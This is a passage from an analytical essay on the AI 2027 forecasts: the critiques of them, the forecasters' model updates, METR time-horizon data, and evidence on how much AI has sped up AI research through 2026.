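Some of titotal's criticisms were about differences between the text and the code. The text described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Jurkovic's dates were mostly earlier than the fitted curve's, and Lifland's covered a much wider range. The text also said that changing the assumed maximum score made little difference, which was true only for the values tested, and called one case exponential even though AI help made it superexponential. Lifland and colleagues clarified all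 these points but denied misrepresenting the code. They noted that the forecasters' own dates were in the text, and titotal withdrew a claim that they weren't. Lifland and colleagues also accepted that the RE-Bench step had little purpose, and later dropped it.

The published graph was a clearer mistake. It showed a curve rising through METR's data towards a superhuman coder in 2027, with a caption saying that each doubling got 15% easier. The curve didn't come from the simulation, which used 10%. Kokotajlo and Alexander nevertheless cited new models that landed on it as early support for their forecast. Lifland later found that the curve didn't follow the 15% rule either, because of another coding mistake. He and his colleagues apologised and replaced the graph.

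They argued that the wrong graph had made their case look weaker than it was. Its curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical simulation ending in March 2027, so the new models would have been above the correct curve instead of on it. That's true, but they acknowledge that it is mostly evidence that the horizon was doubling quickly, not that each doubling was taking less time than the last.

Finally, titotal showed how little the data constrain the forecast. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 data points METR had at the time, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. With other plausible curves, the superhuman coder could arrive within a year, in ten years or never. Lifland and colleagues agreed with this point, but they still think it is worth choosing the most plausible curve and publishing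 the result.

### What Lifland changed

Lifland had already updated the forecast before the critique appeared, in response to suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The May 2025 update moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 for the trend extension, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the benchmarks-and-gaps method. The table shows how much the main changes delayed each median, according to the AI Futures Project.

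| Change in May 2025 | Trend extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Better modelling of diminishing returns to research | 13 months | 8 months |
| Superexponential growth becomes more likely as the horizon gets longer | 5 months | −1 month |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months | 2 months |
| Slower growth in research staff | none | 4 months |
| Slower growth in compute | none | 2 months |
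| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month | 1 month |

(Lifland also raised software's share of progress from 50% to 55%, which brought the medians forward by one and three months.)

The original forecast hadn't properly accounted for research getting harder as it progresses. Correcting this weakened the effect of AI's help, and it was the largest change, larger than any change to the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland also lowered the probability of superexponential growth from the start to 25%, but made it likely to begin later, at longer horizons. This fits his arguments better than a fixed 45% chance from the start.

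Correcting the speedup mistake delayed the trend extension's median by another nine months, to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and colleagues call this a substantial change but a normal one in a new field. They still defend giving superexponential growth a large probability, using judgement where data are scarce, and the claim that 2027 was plausible. Their December 2025 replacement model kept the same kind of curve, with a central estimate that each doubling is 8% easier than the last.

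The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, accepted many of titotal's points, including that the forecast should have included more uncertainty, that the shrinking release delay pointed the other way, and that the assumed speedups didn't match the past. He also found the list of gaps after RE-Bench mostly guesswork. But he thought later doublings probably do get easier, because someone who can sustain a project for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining one for ten. He also saw no need for the curve to fit the distant past, since it describes an effect that should begin only once AI is reasonably capable.

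Mowshowitz concluded that the criticisms changed "only the price", meaning the dates and probabilities, and not the basic story of AI speeding up its own development. He is right that the story doesn't depend on this particular curve. Lifland estimated that someone who ruled out inherent superexponential growth but accepted the rest of his updated model would still get more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. But the purpose of a timelines forecast is to estimate dates, and a change from 55% to 30% could reasonably change someone's plans.

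### Should anyone act on a forecast like this?

titotal thinks people shouldn't make important decisions using a model that has neither a strong theoretical basis nor a good record of matching data. They should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty and avoid actions that would be very costly if the forecast were wrong. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, on the grounds that precise dates would only encourage overconfidence.

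Lifland and colleagues replied that people have to rely on some forecast. Someone who goes to law school pays a lot now for benefits over several decades. If they ignore AI when deciding whether to go, they in effect assume it won't transform legal work soon. Lifland thinks a rough model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, and he adjusts for what the model leaves out. His overall median in April 2025 was 2030, later than either of his models gave.

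Both sides recommend plans that work under great uncertainty, but they disagree about what such plans require. No single plan is best for both an early and a late takeoff. An alignment team that expects takeoff in 2027 should work on methods it can use with current models, while a team that expects it in 2040 can train new researchers and start on theory. The forecast supports preparing for an early takeoff, which makes sense as long as the chance of one isn't small. It is much less useful for choosing between preparing for 2027 and preparing for 2029, because correcting a few mistakes moved the median by more than two years.

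A reader who works on AI safety commented on the reply that he thought superintelligence would more likely than not require at least one further breakthrough, because current models had fundamental limitations in working independently over long periods. A curve fitted to METR's data can't be used to estimate how long such a breakthrough would take. Allowing for this possible delay would widen the forecast's range and make the earliest dates less likely.

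### What METR's 2026 data show

METR's newer results show faster growth than the forecast assumed, but they don't show that doubling times are getting shorter. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The new estimates lowered the doubling time for models released since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Growth was slower over longer periods. Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, with data up to April 2026, lists METR's fitted doubling times as about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole series.

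Shorter doubling times for more recent periods could result from superexponential growth or from a single change from a slow exponential to a faster one. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that task length has recently grown about tenfold a year and forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. It fell from 109 to 89 days because of new tasks, not newer models. That 18% drop is about what the forecast's superexponential curve predicts over two doublings, so a real change of that size would be hard to tell apart from the effect of changing the tasks.

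The forecasters had a similar problem with GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The implied doubling time is seven months if measured from Claude's release in February, or about five if measured from the forecast's publication in April (Lifland and colleagues give four in a footnote, but they miscounted the months).

The table compares METR's 50% horizons with three curves that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about one hour. Two use the forecast's doubling time of 4.5 months, without AI help. The third is a plain exponential with a doubling time of 3.2 months, chosen afterwards to match Claude Opus 4.6.

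| Model | METR's estimate | Exponential, 4.5 months | Superexponential, 4.5 months at first | Exponential, 3.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 4 hours | 4.3 hours | 7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.8 hours | 6.8 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | at least 16 hours | 7.4 hours | 9.4 hours | 17 hours |

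Both of the forecast's curves are too low, and after a year they are still so close together that measurement error could hide the difference. A faster exponential with a constant doubling time fits well enough. If it continued, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months by late 2027 and Lifland's of 10 years by mid-2029, even without AI speeding up research. If the faster pace lasts, then, an early superhuman coder depends less on superexponential growth than it seemed to in April 2025.

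The new data count against using the seven-month doubling trend to predict 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for 2026 already looked much too conservative, and that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview could be far too low. This makes the forecast hard to test, because its two curves separate clearly only at longer horizons. By February 2027, they would reach about 40 and 150 hours. To tell them apart, METR would need many more tasks that take experts weeks, and would have to pay people to complete them for comparison. Even then, a clear acceleration wouldn't show that long tasks are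 inherently easier to learn, since AI speeding up research would have the same effect.

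## How much has AI sped up real AI research so far?

AI has made AI researchers more productive, but nobody has measured how much it speeds up algorithmic progress. In AI 2027's scenario, the progress multiplier is 1.5x in early 2026 and, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), 1.9x by the end of that year. The real multiplier was probably below 1.5x in early 2026, though AI's role in research has grown quickly since then.

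People often confuse four measures of how much AI helps:

- The share of code that AI writes. This could reach 100% without speeding up research, if people spent all the time they saved on checking the code.
- Speed on single tasks, meaning how much sooner someone finishes a given piece of work with AI.
- Output per researcher, such as the amount of code or the number of experiments per day. Extra output helps only if it is useful.
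- The pace of algorithmic progress. Only this is a progress multiplier.

The first and third can look impressive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and that the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures are self-reported, and neither means that research goes five or eight times as fast, because AI may write more lines than a task needs and someone has to review them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law predicts.

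### Controlled trials of coding

The best evidence on individual tasks comes from two trials by METR. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks. The developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they had expected it to save time.

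The tools in that trial are now well out of date. METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
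| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

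One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has nine 2-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI but 2 with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speedup of 1.9x. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the trial would show no speedup.

On the other hand, the developer might never have done the 20-hour task without AI. Some participants told METR that they chose different tasks when they had AI agents, so the hours saved may overstate the value gained. Some also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

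*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found speedups between 5% and 25% depending on the context, compared with 6% overall. Adjusting for the missing developers and tasks, using deliberately generous values, gave about 20%. The tools of late 2025 therefore seem likely to have produced a modest average speedup, though the heaviest users may have gained much more. But the experiment covered open-source software projects, and a given speedup in coding should speed up AI research by less.

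### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys give much higher numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a median coding speedup of 2x in one survey and a speedup of roughly 4x in a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview.

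These answers could easily be too high, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI would help when it was slowing them down. Some of the surveys are also small. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. Anthropic used the survey because the model had done too well on most of the company's tests for them to be informative.

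Even a real 4x gain in researchers' productivity wouldn't be a 4x progress multiplier. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates of diminishing returns appeared earlier, give labour only about a third of the weight in research effort and computing power the rest. If labour and chips replace each other moderately well, then as a rough approximation:

research speedup = (labour speedup)^(1/3)

| Speedup of researchers' own work | Speedup of research |
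|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.12x |
| 2x | 1.26x |
| 4x | 1.59x |

By this formula, AI has to make researchers about 3.4 times as productive to give AI 2027's 1.5x multiplier, and 6.9 times as productive to give 1.9x. The surveys would support 1.5x only if the highest survey result were nearly right and applied to all of researchers' work, including choosing experiments. The formula leaves out gains from using chips better, for example by catching bugs before a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect these gains to be the main benefit once AI is a superhuman coder.

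### What the laboratories measure

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of how much their researchers use AI. All of these figures are self-reported.

Anthropic rated its research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying the problem to deploying the solution. At AL4, AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level where Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, and that no area of the work had reached AL5.

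This index shows how people and AI divide the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% were a share of researchers' time, and Claude did that part instantly but helped with nothing else, the researchers would work about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, but time spent supervising Claude would reduce it. The steep rise since February is more informative than the level, because it means that trials and surveys from early 2026 may already understate AI's contribution.

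Anthropic's figures also give some evidence on whether companies use AI mainly for capabilities. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the share used for AI-driven research. So safety researchers there seem to have adopted AI at least as readily as their colleagues. This doesn't show that AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, and Raj reports that Anthropic warns computing power is an imperfect measure of effort.

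The total running time of AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation overtook human working time in June. By mid-August, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median user among its researchers used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, so these figures don't mean that OpenAI has quadrupled its research staff. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Planning made up only a tiny share of the text that agents produced. (Good plans can be short, so this share may understate how much agents help with planning.)

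OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI had far more chips by then, so some of the increase would have happened without AI agents. OpenAI believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures on code and experiments.

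In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Researchers allocated more chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. We would expect this if they had more experiments than their chips could run.

### Has algorithmic progress itself become faster?

None of these measurements gives the pace of algorithmic progress, and existing estimates of that pace vary too much to reveal a 1.5x speedup. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that algorithms for initial training become about three times as efficient each year. For all stages of training together, they cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5 times a year and a 2026 estimate of 10 times.

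If AI made a threefold yearly gain happen 1.5 times as fast, the yearly gain would be 3^1.5, or about 5.2-fold. That is well within the range of the estimates, so they can't show whether such a speedup has happened. The higher numbers in later estimates aren't evidence of acceleration either, because researchers used different methods and measured different parts of training.

Outsiders also lack reliable figures for the computing power used to train most models since 2024, so they can't tell whether a model is better because of its algorithms or because its developer used more chips. For example, the release of Claude Mythos Preview soon after two other strong models looked like an acceleration, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that it is one data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute could explain it.

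AI companies could supply much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing power went into new models, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances came from AI. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Such data would make the multiplier much easier to estimate. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* argues that the data may be less useful for predicting what comes next, because experts who disagree about how AI research works can interpret the same data differently.

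### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Even an accurate progress multiplier wouldn't show whether takeoff had begun. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast and the speedup never grew, progress would be faster but wouldn't keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction with a model that has a threshold much like the r of 1 discussed earlier. In the model's simplest version, researchers can become more productive without crossing that threshold.

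Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to the threshold. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in staff or computing power. It happens if the following product is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their values are:

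- Return to research: about 1. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow about threefold a year.
- Points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress: about 6.5. Here, a unit means making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient.
- Gain in research effort per point: unknown. To bring the product above 1, it must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research effort 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

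For a rough comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes engineers 4 times as productive, as in Anthropic's survey, the average gain per point is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. The product is then a little under 0.6, so the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough.

The average gain of 9% per point is probably too high, because engineers may overestimate their own speedup and their work is only part of research effort. If labour has a third of the weight, the gain per point falls to about 3%. But the recent effect could also be much stronger than the average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points or fewer, each of those points would have been worth at least the required 15%.

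The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year while research effort still grows threefold, the required gain falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which published estimate of algorithmic progress is used. The threshold could instead be higher than 15% if total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, because each unit of effort would then be achieving less. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

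In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The loop shows signs of getting stronger. The paper cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is some evidence of improving research taste, which AI 2027's later multipliers depend on.

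Even a stronger loop could produce only a short burst of progress. AI agents do best at optimisation problems whose results a computer can check quickly. If AI could improve only a process that uses half the chips in training, by Amdahl's law training as a whole could never become more than twice as efficient. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to get better at improving the rest of training too.

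### How the AI Futures Project graded its predictions

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on track and the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The group gave each measure a pace relative to the story, where 1x means it moved as fast as predicted. It then averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power, before combining the categories. This gave overall results between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace. Counting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Averaging by category first was a sensible way to keep one category from dominating, but it lowered the result considerably.

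| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |

(The time horizon was on pace compared with a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace of the faulty published graph.)

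Research speedup did much worse, with a score of 17%. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, this number describes the pace of change, not the share of the predicted speedup that AI gives. The score is low mostly because the group now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had estimated. By the end of 2025, its estimate had only risen to about where the story began. The timelines forecast started from a multiplier of about 1.1x, so the group probably put the real multiplier near that level then, a few months before the story reaches 1.5x.

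The low score therefore doesn't show that AI's help had stopped growing. It is also based on a comparison of judgements, since nobody had measured the multiplier at either date. One reader of the grading was surprised that research speedup scored so badly while the time horizon was on pace, and suspected that the group was underestimating the speedup.

AI 2027's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expects slower growth in training compute and research staff, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

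This extrapolation assumes that everything in the scenario moves at one average pace. But AI's research ability could stall for years while revenue grows on schedule, or it could improve much faster than valuations. The timing of a takeoff depends most on the research speedup, which is the measure furthest behind the scenario and has the least reliable data.

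## How did the authors' replacement model change the speedups?

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a progress multiplier for each milestone. The AI Futures Model, which replaced it in December 2025, calculates the multiplier from how much coding AIs do, how many chips the company has and how good its research taste is. Before AI fully automates coding, it speeds up research much less in the new model than in the old one, which is the biggest reason that milestone moved about three to five years later. The median takeoff is also slower, though more than a third of simulations are still as fast as AI 2027's median. The model has no variable for alignment research.

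### The three stages

The model measures how capable AI is by its effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Effective compute is the amount of compute a company would need to train an equally capable AI with present-day methods. If a company uses 10 times as many chips and its methods are 10 times as efficient, its effective compute is 100 times as high.

The first stage ends with the automated coder (AC), which can replace all of a company's human coders. If a present-day company gave an AC 5% of its compute, the AC would get as much coding done as the human staff would without AI. To estimate when the AC will arrive, the forecaster chooses the time horizon it would need and extends METR's trend to that point. The forecaster adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for each doubling of the time horizon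 being easier than the last. During this stage, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve.

In the second stage, AI catches up with people in research taste. In the model, the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. As effective compute grows, AI moves up this scale and replaces the researchers it has overtaken. This adds little at first, because AI replaces the weakest researchers first. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher whose taste matches that of the company's best human researcher.

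In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves until it approaches the limits of intelligence. On the way, it becomes a superintelligent AI researcher, then an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally a superintelligence. The group calls the second of these TED-AI and uses it as its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Some of these milestones are easier to reach than their 2025 versions. A superhuman coder had to match a staff 30 times as large, with every coder as good as the company's best and 30 times as fast, whereas an AC only has to match the existing staff. The definition of the superhuman researcher also dropped its two factors of 30. A lower multiplier at a milestone is therefore partly due to the new definition.

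### Where a speedup now comes from

The central equation is a simple product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and chips. The model combines them using the earlier formula for how much computing power limits research, with a ρ of about −0.155. That gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, so a fixed stock of chips sets a maximum research speed. Adding coders also has diminishing returns, because not every task can be divided among them. The model takes roughly the square root of the number of coders, so 100 times as many do the work about 10 times as fast.

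Research effort then improves software:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort × (software efficiency)^(−β)

The exponent β describes how much harder discoveries become as efficiency rises. With Lifland's median value of 0.315, the same effort produces about 20% less growth after each doubling of efficiency. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more coding and improves AI's taste, and that raises research effort again.

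The progress multiplier is research effort with AI divided by research effort without it, at the same stage of research. The table shows how it depends on coding speed and taste if the number of chips stays the same. The group's 90% interval for the maximum speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2x to 201x, and the table uses 20x, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The table is a simplified reconstruction, not output from the full model.

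| Speed of coding | Research speed with unchanged taste | Research speed with 3.7 times better taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26x | 1.1x | 4x |
| 10x | 2.1x | 7.9x |
| 32x | 3x | 11x |
| 100x | 3.9x | 14x |
| Unlimited | 20x | 74x |

The top row corresponds to the group's estimate that, at the start of 2026, having AI was like having 1.6 times as many software engineers. The resulting 1.1x matches the multiplier Lifland's settings gave at the time. AI 2027's story has 1.5x in early 2026.

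The 32x is the full model's median coding speedup when the AC arrives, as of August 2026. It makes research about 3 times as fast, before counting any improvement in taste. AI 2027 assumed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold and research 5-fold. In the replacement model, a 100-fold coding speedup makes research 3.9 times as fast, so the two models give similar research speedups from very fast coding.

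The two models differ more about the later milestones. Even with unlimited coding, reaching a 250x multiplier with a fixed supply of chips would require research taste 12.5 times as good as the median researcher's, and reaching 2,000x would require taste 100 times as good.

### Why full automation of coding moved later

The AI Futures Project compared the old trend-extension model with the new model, using Lifland's median value for every input. The old model's date for a superhuman coder was January 2027 if time horizons grow superexponentially, or September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new model's date is December 2031. The group breaks down the gap of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

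| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need chips as well as labour | 1 year |

AI's help has less effect in the replacement model partly because the original model didn't properly account for diminishing returns, a mistake the May 2025 update had already addressed. In the original model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the replacement, growth doubles at first and then slows as discoveries get harder. If effort otherwise keeps growing at a steady rate and β is 0.315, growth eventually returns to its earlier rate, with software about nine times as efficient as it would have been without the doubling.

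The new model also gives smaller speedups on the way to the superhuman coder. The old model optimistically assumed that an AI halfway there in effective compute would give half of the final speedup, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. About half of the difference in these speedups comes from that assumption, and the other half comes from the coding mistake described earlier.

Most of the delay therefore came from better modelling, and the group says its modelling changes moved its forecasts more than the evidence that had appeared since April 2025 did. The delay shows how much the early date depended on assumed speedups from AIs that were still far from automating coding. It doesn't mean that AI progress had stalled.

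### Does the feedback loop still accelerate?

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumed that research would keep accelerating even without new chips. To test this in the new model, the group asks whether better taste alone would make each doubling of the progress multiplier come faster than the last. It calls this outcome a taste-only singularity.

The answer depends on β and on m, the number of times AI's taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than discoveries get harder. The length of each doubling compared with the previous one is:

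2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone can't sustain the acceleration. The ratio m/β, which corresponds to the r discussed earlier, is 0.79, below the threshold of 1. The group says the AI 2027 model used an r of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. Both are lower than the value of about 4 implied by the written forecast, but all three are above 1.

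Most of this change comes from m, the pace at which AI's taste improves. The authors estimated m from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills, instead of working backwards from a guess about human-only time. This is better evidence, though taste might not improve at the same pace as those skills.

The new model's results are very uncertain. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings, taste alone makes doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. Takeoff can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps adding chips and AI keeps getting better at coding. The new model gives a 38% chance that getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than AI 2027's median. It gives extremely slow takeoffs a lower probability than the old model did, since adding chips can keep progress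 going when software research stalls.

An early takeoff is also more likely to be fast. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a stronger feedback loop than the AI 2027 model had with median inputs. The group deliberately linked the inputs for coding and taste, so an AI that learns to code quickly tends to develop taste quickly too. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He suspects a later takeoff could be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated so many chips by then.

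### Two forecasters, two sets of dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland each choose their own inputs, then adjust the results for what the model leaves out.

In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the AC. He adjusted this to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because training data might be a bottleneck. His 80% interval was mid-2027 to 2085. He forecast a faster takeoff than the model did, because AI could also speed up chip design and production. He raised the chance of going from AC to superintelligence in less than one year from 26% to 30%, and in less than three years from 43% to 60%.

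Kokotajlo kept the model's median for the AC but widened the range on both sides. He felt intuitively that the AC couldn't be more than five years away, and he still expected roughly the events of AI 2027, perhaps a year or two later. He also adjusted takeoff to be faster. His median inputs gave an AC in 2034 if time horizons grew exponentially, about five years later than if they grew superexponentially.

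Some newspapers reported the new model as a much bigger retreat from the old forecast than it was. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explains that these newspapers compared the old forecast's most likely year, 2027, with the new model's median. Some also mistook the default results on the model's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's. The table compares the old and new medians.

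| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo: coding automated | Kokotajlo: TED-AI | Lifland: coding automated | Lifland: TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | December 2030 | early 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | about mid-2029 | mid-2030 | about mid-2033 |

(The April 2025 dates for coding are for the superhuman coder, and the later ones are for the easier AC. The group's later posts put Lifland's starting point for the AC at early 2032 instead of mid-2032.)

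Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI therefore moved two to three years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved three to four years later. Both then moved about a year and a half earlier by April 2026.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates moved earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected. METR's new task set and newly tested models both pointed to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC needs from three years to one.

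Lifland estimated the required horizon at 125 years, and in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog he showed how much this contributed to his disagreement with Kokotajlo. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time with Lifland's moved Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028. Replacing the required horizon as well moved it to December 2029, almost the same date as Lifland's own settings gave. Their estimates of the required horizon differ because Kokotajlo thinks an AC can be less reliable, and because they count the length of a task differently when many people work on it at once.

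Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about takeoff mostly because they expect AI's research taste to improve at different rates. On the model's scale, Kokotajlo used a slope of 3.0 and Lifland used 2.1. Replacing only Kokotajlo's slope with Lifland's lengthened Kokotajlo's takeoff (AC to superintelligence) from 1 year to 1.75 years.

### The August 2026 update

In August, the group reduced its reliance on time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which added Brendan Halstead as a third forecaster, also estimates the AC's date from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. The forecasters give coding uplift the most weight because they find it easier to say what uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon it would need.

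The simplest version assumes that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the AC arrives. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If the growth starts from 2x in August 2026, the AC would arrive around May 2028.

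This calculation depends heavily on the current uplift and its doubling time, which are the hardest numbers to measure. If the current uplift were 1.2x, at the upper end of what Kokotajlo takes from METR's trial, the AC would arrive about a year later. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would arrive in late 2027. The 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo argues that employees' overestimates affect the trend less than the level, as long as the overestimates aren't growing. His own estimate is five months because he partly defers to researchers who think uplift is growing more slowly.

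All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident, but he chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

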